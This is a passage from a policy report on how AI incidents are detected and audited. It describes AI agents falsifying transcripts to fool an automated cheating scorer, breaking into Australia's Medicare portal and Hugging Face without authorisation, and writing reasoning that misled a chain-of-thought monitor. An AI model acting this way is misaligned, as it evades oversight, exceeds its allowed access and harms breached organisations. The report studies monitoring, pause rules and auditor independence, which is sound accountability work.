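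The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it. The public account of how staff handled the warnings in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI chose the 7 to 13 July period and left the exact instructions it gave the agents out of its own report.

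OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. It could redact any non-public information from their report, but had agreed at the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, but OpenAI does not say in its report whether they are. An investigator would want a second record of each command, made by equipment the agent cannot reach.

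### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in Canberra on 23 November:

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
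| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government inbox | 83 |
| 11 September | An official sees the email | 84 |

The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking months to inform the government. OpenAI said it learned of the access only in August, during a check for misaligned activity by its models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. By that account, better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the access, but not the 29 days it then took to report it.

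OpenAI says its review found that the agent did not reach patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The Australian government had no chance to check this during those 83 days.

### Different causes

Of the five steps in the first section (access, opening, recognising, reporting and response), the companies had access in every case, but failed at different later steps:

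| Case | Step that failed | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Opening the record | Nobody was monitoring the transcripts in real time |
| OpenAI, late May | Reporting | Leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board in early July |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Recognising or responding | Staff identified the source of the alert but judged that the test could continue |
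| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Opening the record | OpenAI did not use its product monitoring on these tests |
| Medicare, June to August | Opening the record | OpenAI found the access only in a later review |
| Medicare, August to September | Reporting | OpenAI waited, then used a general inbox |

There were too many transcripts for people to read them all, but that does not explain why nobody looked sooner. Once Anthropic had a reason to search, it found the first three incidents in only a day. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at a single alert and correctly identified its source. They may have found it unremarkable because signs of hacking are expected in a hacking test.

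Companies often checked their records because of events outside the company. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and found its fourth incident because METR needed files. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack with Hugging Face's help. Cloudflare learned of its unauthorised certificates from a public mailing list. A company that waits for such events will find its worst incidents only if someone else happens to have a similar problem or notices the damage.

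### What the companies have changed

Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now aims to monitor the chain of thought in all work that gives a model access to tools. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

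The most important change may be what happens after an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, a system pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the test in June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule would still fail if staff accepted "it's only a hacking test" as a reason to continue.

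Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and says Anthropic has built a similar tool. In its August report, OpenAI expected staff to order the pause and was still working on software to stop a test if they didn't respond.

Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly suspended its own tests. Reuters (2026) reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some high-risk training environments stayed shut until staff could review them or update the monitoring. Anthropic has also set requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

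Anthropic tested several monitors on the earlier incidents, with mixed results:

| Monitor | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber filters from Claude Fable 5, a released model | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Filters for dangerous actions in its coding product | Would have blocked two of the three |
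| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The last monitor failed because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July. A monitor that judges commands and network traffic separately from the model's explanations would be harder to mislead in this way.

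METR also checked its own tests and said at the end of August that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

### Records in the companies' own hands

Nearly all the evidence in these cases comes from logs that the companies wrote, stored and searched themselves. Outsiders can confirm parts of it. Hugging Face's evidence matches OpenAI's account of the July attack, and an organisation that Claude broke into could look for traces in its own systems. But these checks cover only incidents that have already been disclosed, so they can't show whether a company has disclosed all of them.

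Anthropic's missing transcripts show how hard that would be to establish. The company had good reason to find them and unrestricted access to its own files, but its first search still missed a set. An outside investigator with only the first collection would have had no obvious way to tell that it was incomplete. Publishing a daily hash of the logs would not reveal runs that were never logged. To detect those, an investigator would need a count of test runs from another source, such as the job scheduler or a network tap.

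Outside organisations also run tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute found, in its own testing, an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic does not count this among its four incidents, so a complete list would need outside testers' records as well as the developer's.

METR's agreement to investigate the four Anthropic incidents is broader than its terms at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the incident periods. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from its investigation of the hacking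 incidents.

That November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that the public may see little of the evidence even when investigators see a great deal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access in October for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied only on an internal Anthropic report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but made no redactions.

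The three reviews differ in what the investigators saw and what they could publish:

| Review | Evidence | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, August | About 1,300 OpenAI transcripts and interviews with staff | Nothing else important, except where noted |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | One internal Anthropic report | Nothing |
| METR, November | Extensive access to evidence about Anthropic's research | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

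The review with no redactions had the narrowest access, so a lack of redactions is weak evidence of how much the investigators could check. For now, the companies also decide whether to disclose such incidents. In November, Australia's government accepted a recommendation to make reporting compulsory.

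## Who may demand AI records, and who can check them

Outsiders can get an AI company's records if a law lets them demand the records, if the company agrees, or if a court orders the company to hand them over during a lawsuit. The laws are new, and most let an official collect documents but don't require anyone to check whether they are true.

### European powers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, including the number of weights, the origin of the training data, the training compute and the energy used. *Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can presumably also request job-scheduler logs, if the provider has kept them.

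The article includes no test of whether the documents are authentic or complete. It relies on fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Even a large fine deters false answers only if the Commission has a fair chance of discovering them.

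The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal compliance talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the questions concerned safety and security. It added that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, though cash.ch's headline names OpenAI and Anthropic.

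If the replies are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that it can demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

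Evaluators with access to the weights could check one of the two inputs to a rule-of-six compute estimate, the number of weights. The weights don't show the other input, the number of tokens the provider used in training. To check that, evaluators would need the training records and some way to test them, such as repeating a few training steps.

The Commission may not be ready to use all these powers. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* described European officials as dependent on companies to offer access. OpenAI had offered them one of its models, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. By September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

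### American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

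A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must explain the removals as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the two versions. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but this requirement doesn't oblige them to use any.

The other state measures differ mainly in what they do about auditors:

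| Measure | Main provisions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state oversight office | No compulsory independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | An independent auditor |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers that apply, which gives the developers a legal defence if someone sues them | Voluntary certification |
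| California AB 1405, in its 2025 form | AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which takes complaints about them | Rules for auditors, but no duty to have an audit |

Illinois comes closest to requiring a real test of the records. Its auditors will learn more if they can draw their own samples from the original logs. An auditor who reads only what the developer prepared can check that the documents are consistent, but could easily miss a run the developer left out.

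### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

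Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Its four commitments also do not include publishing the auditor's findings. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, agree on the scope and keep the report private. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether governments should later make these steps law. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, though her company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.

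### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already made a stronger promise in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. They had often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Those tests could not have revealed problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

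The arrangements so far vary widely. The first two rows of the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the others come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
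| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

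OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. They also cover METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a fourth evaluator, Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge, because OpenAI will give evaluators some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on the evaluation, rather than employee-like access.

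METR has broader access at Anthropic, but without the architecture it cannot independently repeat a training step or confirm how many weights are active for each token, a number the compute estimate requires. Evaluators judging whether a model behaves badly may not need this information, but a regulator checking a compute threshold would.

Evaluators also need employees who can explain the records. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Employees may also hesitate to point an evaluator to a worrying log because of three dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC article, reports that two of the three dismissed employees believe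 the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed the claim that it was discouraging such contact.

### The ChatGPT logs

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose records that no regulator or evaluator has asked for. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, partly to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

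On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removed those chats within 30 days and objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The court denied a user's request to intervene over privacy concerns. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, but the plaintiffs could still seek access to logs already saved.

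The parties next disputed how many conversations the plaintiffs could see. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of a 20 million sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant to the case.

Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but considered it adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the data. They also held that conversations without copied articles could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what else people use ChatGPT for.

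About 2,000 conversations in the sample would be relevant, by OpenAI's own figure. A random sample of one million would contain about 100, enough to estimate how often such conversations occur to within roughly 20 per cent, compared with about 4 or 5 per cent for the full sample. One million conversations might therefore have been enough to estimate a single overall rate. But the plaintiffs also wanted examples for many different publications, and 100 relevant conversations could easily include none involving a small newspaper.

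The plaintiffs also had to trust OpenAI's sample, since OpenAI held the logs. If OpenAI had committed beforehand to a salted hash of each log entry, and a public randomness beacon had determined the sample, the plaintiffs could have confirmed that nobody had swapped or hand-picked conversations. Users could still delete their chats, because OpenAI could erase the text and the salt and keep only the hash, which would show that an entry had existed without revealing its contents.

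Almost no one else can see these logs. A researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice could learn a lot from the 20 million conversations, but has no claim in the case and no right to see them. The plaintiffs' lawyers can see them but may use them only for the lawsuit. Even the people who wrote the prompts had no say in whether their conversations were included.

### Trade secrets and verdicts

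Companies cite trade secrets as a reason for withholding the records that a compute audit needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as examples of what the company can't publish. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This works well for a precise question, such as whether a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, but less well when the answer depends on judgement.

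*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

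In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have reached that view from the same evidence, so giving an outside reviewer access made a difference, though the public still saw only part of the reasoning.

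METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on the same day as that review, is harder to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR puts the rate at around twice the historical one, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to verify. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details could help competitors and show others how to speed up.

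That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting only one evaluator see it. A second team could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it agrees. EU procedure already allows something similar when the Commission accuses a provider. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can read unredacted documents, including other companies' secrets, but may not share the contents with the provider. If necessary, they must read them on the Commission's premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can still withhold a document.

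### Privacy, security and cost

User privacy is a serious objection to opening conversation logs. Removing names from an account doesn't remove what people write about themselves, and a long conversation may identify its author. A sealed facility that reports only a verdict would protect users better than sending 20 million conversations to opposing lawyers. But lawyers need to argue over actual examples, so a court might not accept a verdict alone. Scheduler logs and power readings contain no conversations, so user privacy is no reason to withhold them.

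Security is a stronger objection to copying a model's weights, because every copy is another target for thieves. When The Decoder reported on the Commission's talks in May, a Commission spokesman gave no details of how it would protect a model. Evaluators can avoid making copies by working on the company's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic, but the company may then be able to watch what they look for and prepare for the next inspection. The EU's power to switch off logging solves this problem, but it also removes logs that might reveal an evaluator stealing the weights.

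Cost is a weak objection to random checks of a large training run. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs about $1,000. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, by the sampling formula given earlier. Repeating those 299 steps would cost about $300,000, or 0.3 per cent of the run. This assumes that the developer has kept enough checkpoints to start from and can reproduce its own arithmetic. If neither is true, the checks could cost the developer much more.

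### Staff and computing power

A shortage of people may limit checking more than the law does. The Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office.

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about 1,100 working hours, enough to read 66,000 transcripts at one a minute. Only seven of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched were from known break-ins, so a random sample of 66,000 would have had about one chance in a thousand of including any.

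Evaluators therefore need AI to search large logs, and the computing power often comes from the company they are examining. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If evaluators search a company's transcripts with that company's model, they should test the search on known violations, as with the positive controls for power sensors. Running part of the search on another developer's model would also help, if the company allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

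### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to please a client who can replace them. The best evidence comes from outside AI, in a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

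Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks more like the old system in Gujarat. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a commercial reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic.

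METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and tokens. METR therefore has to raise money elsewhere. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent if it needs the company's permission to return. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which says that METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. It has also publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted how heavily that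 report relied on non-public evidence, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A regulator could follow the Gujarat model by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The EU can already appoint its own experts, but it may struggle to find experienced ones. It must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months when judging their independence. METR and Apollo have both signed agreements with the companies they evaluate, and few others outside those companies have comparable experience with the companies' records.
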